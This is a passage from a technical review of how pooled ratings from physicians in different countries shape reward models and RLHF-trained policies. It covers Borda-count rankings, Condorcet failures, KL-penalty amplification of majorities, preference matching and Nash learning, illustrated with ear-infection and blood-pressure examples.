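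Because there was only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the effect of a school of practice can't be separated from that of an individual's temperament. Jafari and colleagues also define 5 as the best score on every factor, but read C's averages of over 4.7 on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw more harm than the others. If 5 means the least harm, C was the least concerned about harm of the three, which contradicts the description of C as uniformly strict. The dispute over boundaries remains under either reading of the scale.

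A dataset that recorded only country would give all three the same label. A developer might compare the average boundary scores from American and French psychiatrists, find them similar, and conclude that the two countries share a standard, even though the Americans don't agree on one among themselves.

### International panels

Much larger panels of clinicians exist, but little of the published analysis concerns country. At least 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries have compared AI answers to clinical questions on a platform called MOOVE. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 of their choices and breaks the results down by medical specialty. It mentions regional practice patterns only as another possible way to divide the data.

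They found that the length, clarity and completeness of an answer predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than the clinicians' own ratings of its accuracy and harmlessness. Much of a physician's preference for one answer may therefore have nothing to do with how her country treats the condition.

In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) used MOOVE ratings to check an automated judge, and also measured how well each of 204 human raters agreed with the consensus of the others. The average Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's $\alpha$ does, was 0.32, or 0.54 excluding ties. Physicians working in a single language seem to agree more. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the average $\kappa$ between pairs of physicians was about 0.61.

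The two studies used different tasks, so that gap may not be due to nationality. Raters in the German study judged whether an answer was correct, while MOOVE's clinicians chose the better of two answers, which could both be correct. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also found that agreement varied widely between raters, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The raters with low agreement may have come from countries with unusual norms, or their scores may have been low by chance, since a rater needed only ten comparisons to be included and a $\kappa$ based on so few can be badly off. There is no breakdown by country to help decide between these explanations.

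In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Blankson, 2026), 52 physicians from different regions each ranked three answers to each of three patients' questions from Reddit. For each question, one answer came from GPT-4.0, one from Meta AI and one from a verified physician. GPT-4.0's average rank (1 is best) was 1.55 in North America, 1.59 in Africa and 1.91 in Asia. The human physician's answers ranked last in every region.

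Meta AI came out ahead in Europe and the "Americas", but each had only one respondent, and the abstract and the main text give different averages for both. Asia had eight respondents. Blankson ran no formal tests because the groups were so small, and the survey can't show whether the regions differ. It also didn't measure practice norms. A Nigerian and a Canadian physician might both prefer a clear, thorough answer to a curt one and still disagree about when to prescribe amoxicillin.

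### What a rater's group predicts

Researchers who study offensive language have collected far more data on raters' backgrounds and have found that group membership usually predicts individual judgements poorly. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) covers ten datasets of subjective ratings. Raters' personal characteristics explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%.

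Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether raters' demographic groups help predict their individual judgements. They trained a model to predict which online comments each of 5,002 people would call toxic, with a separate output layer for each person. Then they added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they added the same layers but shuffled people between the groups at random. The models with real groups predicted people's judgements no better than the models with random groups or the original model without groups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

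Group information can help when little else is known about a person. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%. This is compatible with the result from Orlikowski and colleagues, whose starting model had already learned from about 22 ratings by each person, so group information added little.

A reanalysis of another dataset is more relevant to practice norms. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports statistically significant effects of race and age on how offensive 262 people found Reddit comments. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the same ratings with a term for each rater's leniency and found no reliable effect of any demographic characteristic on its own. But the older the raters were, the more their ratings depended on whether a comment contained hateful words. As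 with North and South, the groups hardly differed in their average ratings but reacted differently to particular items.

Orlikowski and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States, so their result doesn't show how much country matters. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared country with other social factors, but for opinions rather than ratings. They took survey answers about values and public issues from 50,116 people in 30 countries, asked ten AI models the same questions, and calculated how closely each person's answers matched each model's.

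Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these matches, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social factors combined, including education, income and religion. Adjusting for those factors barely reduced the gaps between countries, so they weren't just due to countries having different mixes of people.

For most of the models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues looked only at 21 questions about abstract personal values. So people in different countries seem to differ more over concrete issues than over general principles. Practice norms are concrete. Two physicians may both value caution, but one acts on it by prescribing an antibiotic and the other by waiting. This is a reason to expect country to predict clinical judgements better than abstract values. However, Wightman and colleagues surveyed the general public, and clinicians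 share a professional education that may reduce the differences between countries.

### Country as a stand-in for the norm

A physician's country determines which guidelines and laws apply to her and which drugs are available, whereas age groups have no official standards for what counts as offensive. A rater's country should predict their choice fairly well on items where two countries' standards conflict, but it may predict almost nothing on other items. A test that averages over all items will therefore mostly measure how rare the conflicts are.

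In the example of North and South, someone who always guessed the majority's mark would be right 75.65% of the time without knowing the physicians' countries and 77.65% of the time if they knew them. Knowing the countries raises accuracy on the contested items from 50% to 90%, but a developer could easily dismiss the overall gain of two points as not worth the trouble.

The country label will also be wrong about some people. One in ten physicians in the example agrees with the other country's physicians. A doctor who trained in Lagos and works in London might follow either country's practice, and the two specialists in Madrid follow different European guidelines.

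Asking raters directly which standard they apply would be more accurate. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical framework before rating, and for blood pressure the question could simply be which guideline they use. *When the Majority is Wrong* gives some support for this, since adding raters' survey answers to their demographics raised the improvement in prediction from 10% to 22%. However, people don't always follow the standard they name, as the Dutch family doctors who overprescribed antibiotics show.

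Country is a rough proxy, useful mainly for questions on which national guidelines, laws or drug supplies are known to conflict. It is too coarse to represent a physician's whole outlook, but it is easy to record when raters sign up. If a developer keeps only anonymous ID numbers, nobody can later check whether two raters who disagreed came from different countries.

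## Whose ranking does one reward model learn from pooled ratings?

When raters compare only two answers, a reward model trained on their pooled choices learns the majority's ranking. As with the hundred physicians who split 70–30, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals answer A's vote share $p$. The gap between A's score and B's is then

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which statisticians call the log-odds of the vote share. A 60–40 split gives a gap of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405, in favour of the majority's answer. A 51–49 split gives 0.04, and a 90–10 split gives 2.2. The size of the minority affects the gap, but the order of the two answers depends only on which of them has more than half the votes.

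Many clinical questions have more than two reasonable answers, and with three or more the majority's favourite can lose.

### The Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who revived it in 18th-century France. In the version that matters here, an answer's Borda count is its average vote share against the other answers. With $m$ answers,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

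Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope with respect to every answer's score is zero, which means that for each answer $a$

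$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

The left-hand side adds up the vote shares that the model predicts for $a$, and the right-hand side adds up the shares that $a$ actually received. Training makes these totals match for every answer, though the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ and does better than $b$ against every other answer. So $a$ has the higher predicted total and therefore the higher actual total. In a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, the same calculation ranks the players by their points.

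The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with raters judging every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues relax the second assumption. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution, the ranking still follows a Borda count, but answers drawn more often carry more weight in the average. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the result to pairs whose answers aren't drawn independently, as when a developer deliberately matches new answers with the strongest existing ones.

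The proof also assumes that the model can give each answer any score. Real reward models compute all their scores from one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. To take a crude example, if a reward model could detect only an answer's length and longer answers won most comparisons, it would score a padded answer above a shorter one even when every physician preferred the shorter one. Large language models detect far more than length, so failures this blatant should be rare, but the Borda ranking is still an idealisation of what they learn.

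### A winner with few first choices

Suppose the parent in the ear-infection example could get one of three answers: start antibiotics now, take a delayed prescription to use only if the boy doesn't improve, or wait without a prescription. Physicians from several countries rank them as follows (the percentages are invented):

- 45% rank now first, then delayed, then waiting.
- 40% rank waiting first, then delayed, then now.
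- 15% rank delayed first, then waiting, then now.

Each row of the table gives an answer's vote share against the others, its Borda count and the score that training would assign.

| Answer | Against now | Against delayed | Against waiting | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 45% | 45% | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| Delayed | 55% | – | 60% | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Waiting | 55% | 40% | – | 0.475 | −0.07 |

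The model learns to rank the delayed prescription first, although it gets 15% of first choices, and immediate antibiotics last, although they get 45%. Its full ranking (delayed prescription, waiting, immediate antibiotics) is the same as the smallest group's.

Delayed prescribing wins because no one ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. That may not be a problem here, because delayed prescribing is a recognised practice that NICE lists among its options, and a physician from either of the larger groups could accept it.

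A compromise doesn't always win, however. Suppose equal numbers of raters follow each of the 12 European guidelines that set a high or a low dose of amoxicillin, and each rater prefers whichever dose is closer to her own norm. Seven-twelfths of the raters then rank the doses high, middle, low, and the rest rank them in the opposite order. The Borda counts are 0.58 for the high dose, 0.50 for the middle one and 0.42 for the low one, so the model learns the majority's norm. Whenever two groups hold exactly opposite rankings, the option in the middle gets 0.50 and the larger group's favourite gets more.

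In the ear-infection example, immediate antibiotics would win with a count of 0.53 without the 15% of raters who put delayed prescribing first. A small group of raters who favor the compromise can therefore determine the result. A developer who recruits a few more physicians from one country could change the top answer without noticing.

### How an unpopular answer changes the winner

There are also three possible answers for the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84. Answer X prescribes a drug now. Answer Y recommends three months of diet and exercise, followed by a drug if her pressure is still high. Answer Z recommends no treatment and another measurement within five years. Suppose 60% of the raters follow the American guideline and rank the answers X, Y, Z from best to worst. The other 40% follow the European Society of Cardiology and rank them Y, Z, X.

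| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, drug now | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Y, three-month trial | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Z, measure again later | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −0.93 |

X is the first choice of 60% of the raters and beats each rival by 60 to 40, but Y gets the highest score. From these scores, the model would predict that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, when 60% prefer X. If no one had compared Z with anything, X would have scored the usual 0.405 higher than Y. Including Z, which no rater puts first, reverses the order of X and Y because every rater prefers Y to Z, while only 60% prefer X to Z.

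An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner. X is one, and most people would expect it to win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, lists the failure to select Condorcet winners as one of the known defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

How often raters see Z can change which answer wins. If the developer draws answers independently, and comparisons between copies of the same answer count as ties, Y overtakes X once Z makes up more than a fifth of the draws. For example, X wins if the pool contains four versions of X, four of Y and one of Z. If the developer adds two paraphrases of Z, Y wins, even though the physicians' preferences are the same. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a language model, so how often that model produces each answer can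 influence which country's norm the raters appear to favour.

Halpern and colleagues describe correcting for near-duplicates by giving each answer less weight in the loss if the pool contains many similar ones. The developer then has to define similarity, which is awkward in medicine because two answers can be identical except for the dose, and the dose may be what physicians disagree about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If slightly more than a third of the physicians who favour X pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would drop below 0.6 and X would win. Paid raters who see one pair at a time have little opportunity to plan this. A professional society that supplied many raters and wanted its own guideline to prevail could do so more easily.

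Some developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on such labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. X wins two contests, Y one and Z none, so the resulting ranking matches the majority's. But the labels no longer distinguish a 51–49 split from a unanimous vote, and they contain no record of how the 40% voted.

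Other developers have only one rater label each pair, as Ouyang and colleagues mostly did. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority in that case. But the "majority" is then just the one rater who happened to label the pair. If a different random physician judged each pair in the blood pressure example, X would win both its comparisons 36% of the time and Y would win both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, X would beat Y, Y would beat Z and Z would beat X.

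### When majorities form a cycle

A cycle like that can also appear when every rater judges every pair. Suppose answer A recommends only a drug, answer B recommends only a follow-up visit, and answer C recommends both. A third of the raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

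Each answer's Borda count is 0.5, so the three scores are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair. No other scores would fit properly either. A vote share of two-thirds calls for a gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps around any loop of scores add up to zero:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0$$

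The frequency of cycles among physicians is unknown. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, but the result can't hold for every kind of disagreement. If the answers lie on a single scale from less treatment to more, and each rater prefers the answer closer to her own ideal, majorities can't form a cycle however many raters there are. The three blood pressure answers lie roughly on such a scale. Cycles are more likely when answers differ in several ways at once, as A, B and C do.

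A less extreme conflict is enough to prevent a perfect fit. The ear-infection example has no cycle, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.405 instead of zero, so the model predicts that 58% prefer delayed to now when the true figure is 55%.

### Why a better reward model exposes more conflict

A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes a score from that list. Two answers with the same representation therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues studied what happens to pooled preferences as the representation becomes more detailed.

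Their example is the cycle above. Suppose a representation records only whether an answer recommends a drug. A and C both do, so the model can't distinguish them and must predict an even split between them, though two-thirds of raters prefer C. The cycle disappears, because B beats C and loses to A by the same margin, which averages out to a tie. If the representation also records whether the answer recommends a visit, the model can distinguish all three answers, but the cycle returns, and no set of scores can fit it.

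To make this precise, Dong and colleagues compare a reward model's loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ with $\mathcal{L}^*$, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every vote share. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

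Here $\bar p$ is the true vote share on a pair of answers, $\tilde p$ is the average share over all pairs that the model represents identically, and $\hat p$ is the share that the model's scores imply. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, applied to yes-or-no probabilities. The embedding loss measures the information that the representation discards. The agreement cost measures how poorly a single scale fits the remaining preferences.

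For the cycle, the two parts work out as follows, per comparison of two different answers:

| The representation records | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Drug and visit | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The extra detail doesn't reduce the total at all in this case. It only converts one kind of error into the other.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). The simulated raters shared a common ranking but also had built-in cyclic disagreements. As the representation gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size, and the researchers concluded that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal.

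That conclusion calls for caution because a model with a more detailed representation can always ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser model's scores. If training finds the best possible scores, the total can't go up on the same data. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, so incomplete fitting may explain part of the rise. A developer shouldn't choose a cruder reward model in the hope of reconciling physicians from different countries.

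Decomposing the error still matters for pooled ratings because, as reward models get better at telling answers apart, less of their error comes from missing clinically important differences and more comes from fitting conflicting norms with one score. For example, a larger model may be able to distinguish a high dose of amoxicillin from a low one, but one score still can't match the rankings of physicians who disagree about which dose to prescribe.

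### What comparisons leave out

A developer may not care whose ranking the model learns, provided the top answer does the most good on average. Suppose each rater could score every answer's worth on a common scale. An answer's average utility is the mean of its scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to these scores by ordinary least squares would learn the average utility. Comparisons, however, record only which of two answers a rater would score higher.

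Pooled comparisons give the same ranking as average utility if raters differ only by random noise. Each rater's value for an answer must be a shared value plus a random deviation, and the deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This is a fair description of slips by tired raters, but not of differences in practice norms. A physician who values immediate antibiotics more than her colleagues do will usually value waiting less, so her deviations aren't independent. Deviations are also larger on contested answers than on routine ones, so they don't follow the same distribution.

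Without that condition, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, but raters split 50–50 in both. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

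Pooling can go wrong even when the majority and the average agree. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of raters value answer $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value $b$ at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values $c$ at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. Pooled training still ranks $b$ first, much as it ranked the three-month trial above the drug.

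Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation that resembles a dataset with some contested answers. They numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Any answer below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Answers from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a hidden coin flip, so their average value was still their own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and not the average. By Borda count, every contested answer ranks below an uncontested answer worth 0.5, although the contested ones are worth at least 0.8 on average. (The paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the model output a range of scores for each answer.)

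The raters in these examples always choose the answer they prefer, which makes the problem look worse than it is. A real physician who barely prefers A to B will sometimes choose B, while one who strongly prefers A almost never will, so vote shares partly reflect how strong the preferences are. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this helps. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

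Suppose a rater would choose the worst answer over the best one 1% of the time. With one comparison per rater and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3. By the same paper's formula, pooled training without a KL penalty keeps distortion to at most about 5.5. Its exact worst case isn't known, but it is higher than 2.3.

Pooled ratings can underweight the strong preferences of a small group. For example, 2.3% of raters might work where resistant bacteria are common. For them, an answer that covers resistance has a utility of 1 and the other answers have a utility of 0. For everyone else, the answer on resistance has a utility of 0 and each of the others has a utility of 0.01. Raters would then split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of answers, even though the answer on resistance has more than twice the average utility of any other. A rater who cares a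 hundred times as much doesn't have a hundred times the effect on the result, because she can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

Developers could ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In an experiment for *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), raters stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. But money is a poor unit for an international panel, because a physician in Zurich can afford to name a larger sum than one in Lagos. Halpern and colleagues mention another possible signal, the time a rater takes to choose, which may reflect the strength of the preference.

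It also helps to record which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose half the physicians rank the options in the order now, delayed, waiting, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common, so the pooled choices look the same whether the panel is polarised or has no pattern. But a physician who prefers now to delayed always prefers delayed to waiting in the polarised panel, and does so only a third of the time in the patternless one, so linking these two choices for each rater would reveal the difference.

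*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of rater in a pool, and that this requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each rater are enough, given some assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of an answer. Either way, the developer has to know which judgements came from the same rater, and the standard dataset doesn't record this.

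Average utility may be the wrong target for professional ratings. A medical answer should be judged by how much it helps the patient, but a physician can feel strongly about a national habit that makes no difference to anyone's health. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Measuring how strongly physicians feel would help most when the strength of their preference reflects something real about their patients, such as local resistance to a drug.

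## What happens to the minority's standard when an AI is trained on the pooled reward?

A reward model that only mildly prefers the majority's answer can produce an AI that almost always gives that answer. The pooled scores still reflect the size of the minority, but the minority's influence on the trained AI also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, λ, and on what the starting model already tended to answer.

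### From scores to probabilities

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, and this is true only if the bracket has the same value for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives the optimal policy:

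$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}}$$

So training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, the score gap is the log-odds of A's vote share $p$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

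Suppose raters split 60–40 and the starting model gives each answer half the time. After training, the odds of the majority's answer are $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. At λ = 0.1, they are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the majority's answer.

| λ | Raters split 51–49 | Raters split 60–40 | Raters split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
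| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The policy reproduces the raters' split only at λ = 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100.

Real policies may be less extreme than this, because the formula describes the end point of training and developers sometimes stop before reaching it. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores (doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ), so a λ of 0.1 may have quite different effects for two developers.

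The losses add up across questions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user whose tastes are in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three. A physician whose country's standards are in the minority on ear infections, blood pressure and antibiotic doses would likewise get a model that follows none of them, even if 40% of raters agreed with her on each.

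With three answers, the policy amplifies whichever one the reward model ranks first, which needn't be the majority's favourite. In the ear-infection example, the delayed prescription scored 0.20, waiting −0.07 and immediate antibiotics −0.13. With λ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three equally often, the policy recommends a delayed prescription 91% of the time, waiting 6% and immediate antibiotics 3%. Yet 45% of the physicians ranked immediate antibiotics first. For the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84, the policy recommends the three-month trial about 95% of the time, although 60% of raters would rather prescribe a drug now.

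### When the starting model already leans one way

The starting model's answers reflect the text its developers collected. Suppose it gives the minority's answer 99% of the time. With raters split 60–40 and λ = 1, the trained policy gives the majority's answer 1.5% of the time. That rises to 37% at λ = 0.1 and 97% at λ = 0.05. A larger λ, meaning a stronger penalty, therefore protects the starting model's standard, which may or may not be the minority's.

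Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences practically disappear from the policy. They attribute it mainly to starting models that give much more probability to one answer than another, and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. To see how lopsided real models are, they had two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two answers to each prompt. The starting model's probability for one answer relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

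That finding probably overstates the problem for medical advice. A language model's probability for an exact string of words shrinks as the string gets longer, so a long answer looks far less likely than a short one, as Xiao and colleagues suspect. But a model can write "wait two days and come back" in thousands of ways. A parent's chance of getting that advice is the combined probability of all these wordings, which can be high even if each one is very unlikely.

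### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

The second term is the entropy of the policy, which is largest when all answers are equally likely. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, this policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, regardless of how often the starting model gave it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching.

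Plain matching failed on real text because most possible strings of words are gibberish, and without the KL penalty nothing keeps the policy close to a model that writes properly. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is (lower is usually better), was 2,344 after plain matching and about 7 after standard training. The researchers then applied the entropy bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

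This second version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. Most of the mismatch remained, and the average answer more than doubled in length.

Slocum and colleagues later tested a more flexible method that splits the KL penalty into two components, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy near the starting model, and sets the strength of each separately. If the variety term has strength $\tau$ and the other has strength $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{\lambda/\tau} e^{r(y)/\tau}$. Setting $\tau = \lambda$ gives standard training, and $\tau = 1$ gives proportional representation, apart from any remaining influence of the starting model. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, another small open model, the best results came from settings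 between these two, and answers got worse as the method approached full proportionality.

They suggest that noisy data may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Where it is, favouring the majority helps cancel it out. However, majority voting isn't always the better way to handle disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduced toxicity about 53% more by keeping all the ratings than by training on majority votes.

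Matching also has a limitation when there are more than two answers. It reproduces the reward model's scores, which then don't show how many raters prefer each answer. In the ear-infection example, a perfectly matched policy would recommend a delayed prescription 40% of the time, although only 15% of the physicians ranked it first. It would recommend waiting 31% of the time and immediate antibiotics 29%, compared with the 40% and 45% of physicians who ranked those first. In the blood pressure example, the matched policy would have an 11% chance of telling the patient to come back within five years, even though no rater ranked that answer first and all of them preferred the three-month trial to it.

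### Distortion and Nash learning

Matching describes how often each standard appears, not how much good the answers do. Gölz and colleagues measure the latter with distortion, which compares the best achievable average utility with what a method delivers in the worst case. If the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, the best achievable utility is the highest that any policy within the same distance of the starting model could deliver.

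The bounds depend on how reliably raters choose what they prefer. Each rater values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)$. The number $b$ is the sharpness of their choices. (Gölz and colleagues write β.) A rater who picks the worst answer over the best 1% of the time has $b = \ln 99$, or about 4.6. The bounds all involve one quantity:

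$$D(b) = \frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}$$

This is 1.08 at $b = 1$, about 2.3 at $b = 4.6$ (the limit mentioned earlier), and 5 at $b = 10$. Sharper choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about the strength of raters' preferences.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least $D(b)$ | At least $D(b)$ |
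| Nash learning | $D(b)$ | $D(b)$ |
| Standard training | At most $D(b)^2$, and at least about $b$ when $b$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |

Nash learning from human feedback does without the single scale of quality. The developer trains a model to predict the vote share between any two answers, and then looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

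Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The method's guarantee matches the lower limit in the table.

Standard training can do so much worse under a KL limit because the reward model may learn about two answers mostly from their comparisons with a third. In a simplified version of an example from Gölz and colleagues, 95% of raters value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 5% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. With $b = 4.6$, raters prefer A to B 68% of the time. But the developer took C from a stronger model and samples it a hundred times as often as A or B, so nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C. B wins 5.9% of those and A wins 4.8%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps it that way, the policy can only shift between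 A and B, and it shifts towards B. Pooling has then let the 5% minority override everyone else, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.05.

Such failures occur only in an unusual combination of circumstances, in which the answers that raters compare are very different from the ones the starting model writes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a newer result by Oko and colleagues that distortion grows only in proportion to $b$ when the compared answers come from the starting model and the developer caps extreme scores. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a method that recovers the average utility itself under further assumptions about raters.

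A worst-case bound establishes that a method does that badly for some population, but not how common such populations are. Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion on ordinary data, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, with everyone always choosing the coffee they had rated higher. For such choices $b$ is infinite, and so is the theoretical bound. Yet Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served of six groups, which were defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise.

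That group would still have been better off without any training. A policy that served the four coffees equally often had a worst-group distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

Low distortion therefore doesn't protect a minority, and neither does Nash learning. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning without a KL penalty gives all the probability to any answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. It spreads probability across several answers only when majorities form a cycle. The model would always tell the woman with a reading of 134/84 to take a drug, and the 40% of raters who follow the European guideline would have no influence on her advice.

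Adding the KL penalty makes Nash learning look gentler on the minority than it is. With a 60–40 split, an indifferent starting model and λ = 0.1, Nash learning gives the majority's answer 73% of the time, compared with 98% for standard training. The results differ only because Nash learning measures the majority's lead in vote share (0.1 above an even split), while standard training measures it in log-odds (0.405). Making λ about four times smaller would raise Nash learning's figure to 98%. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that the two methods produce the same policy whenever the pairwise preferences reduce to differences between scores, as they always do with two answers.

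### Is a random answer better than a consistent one?

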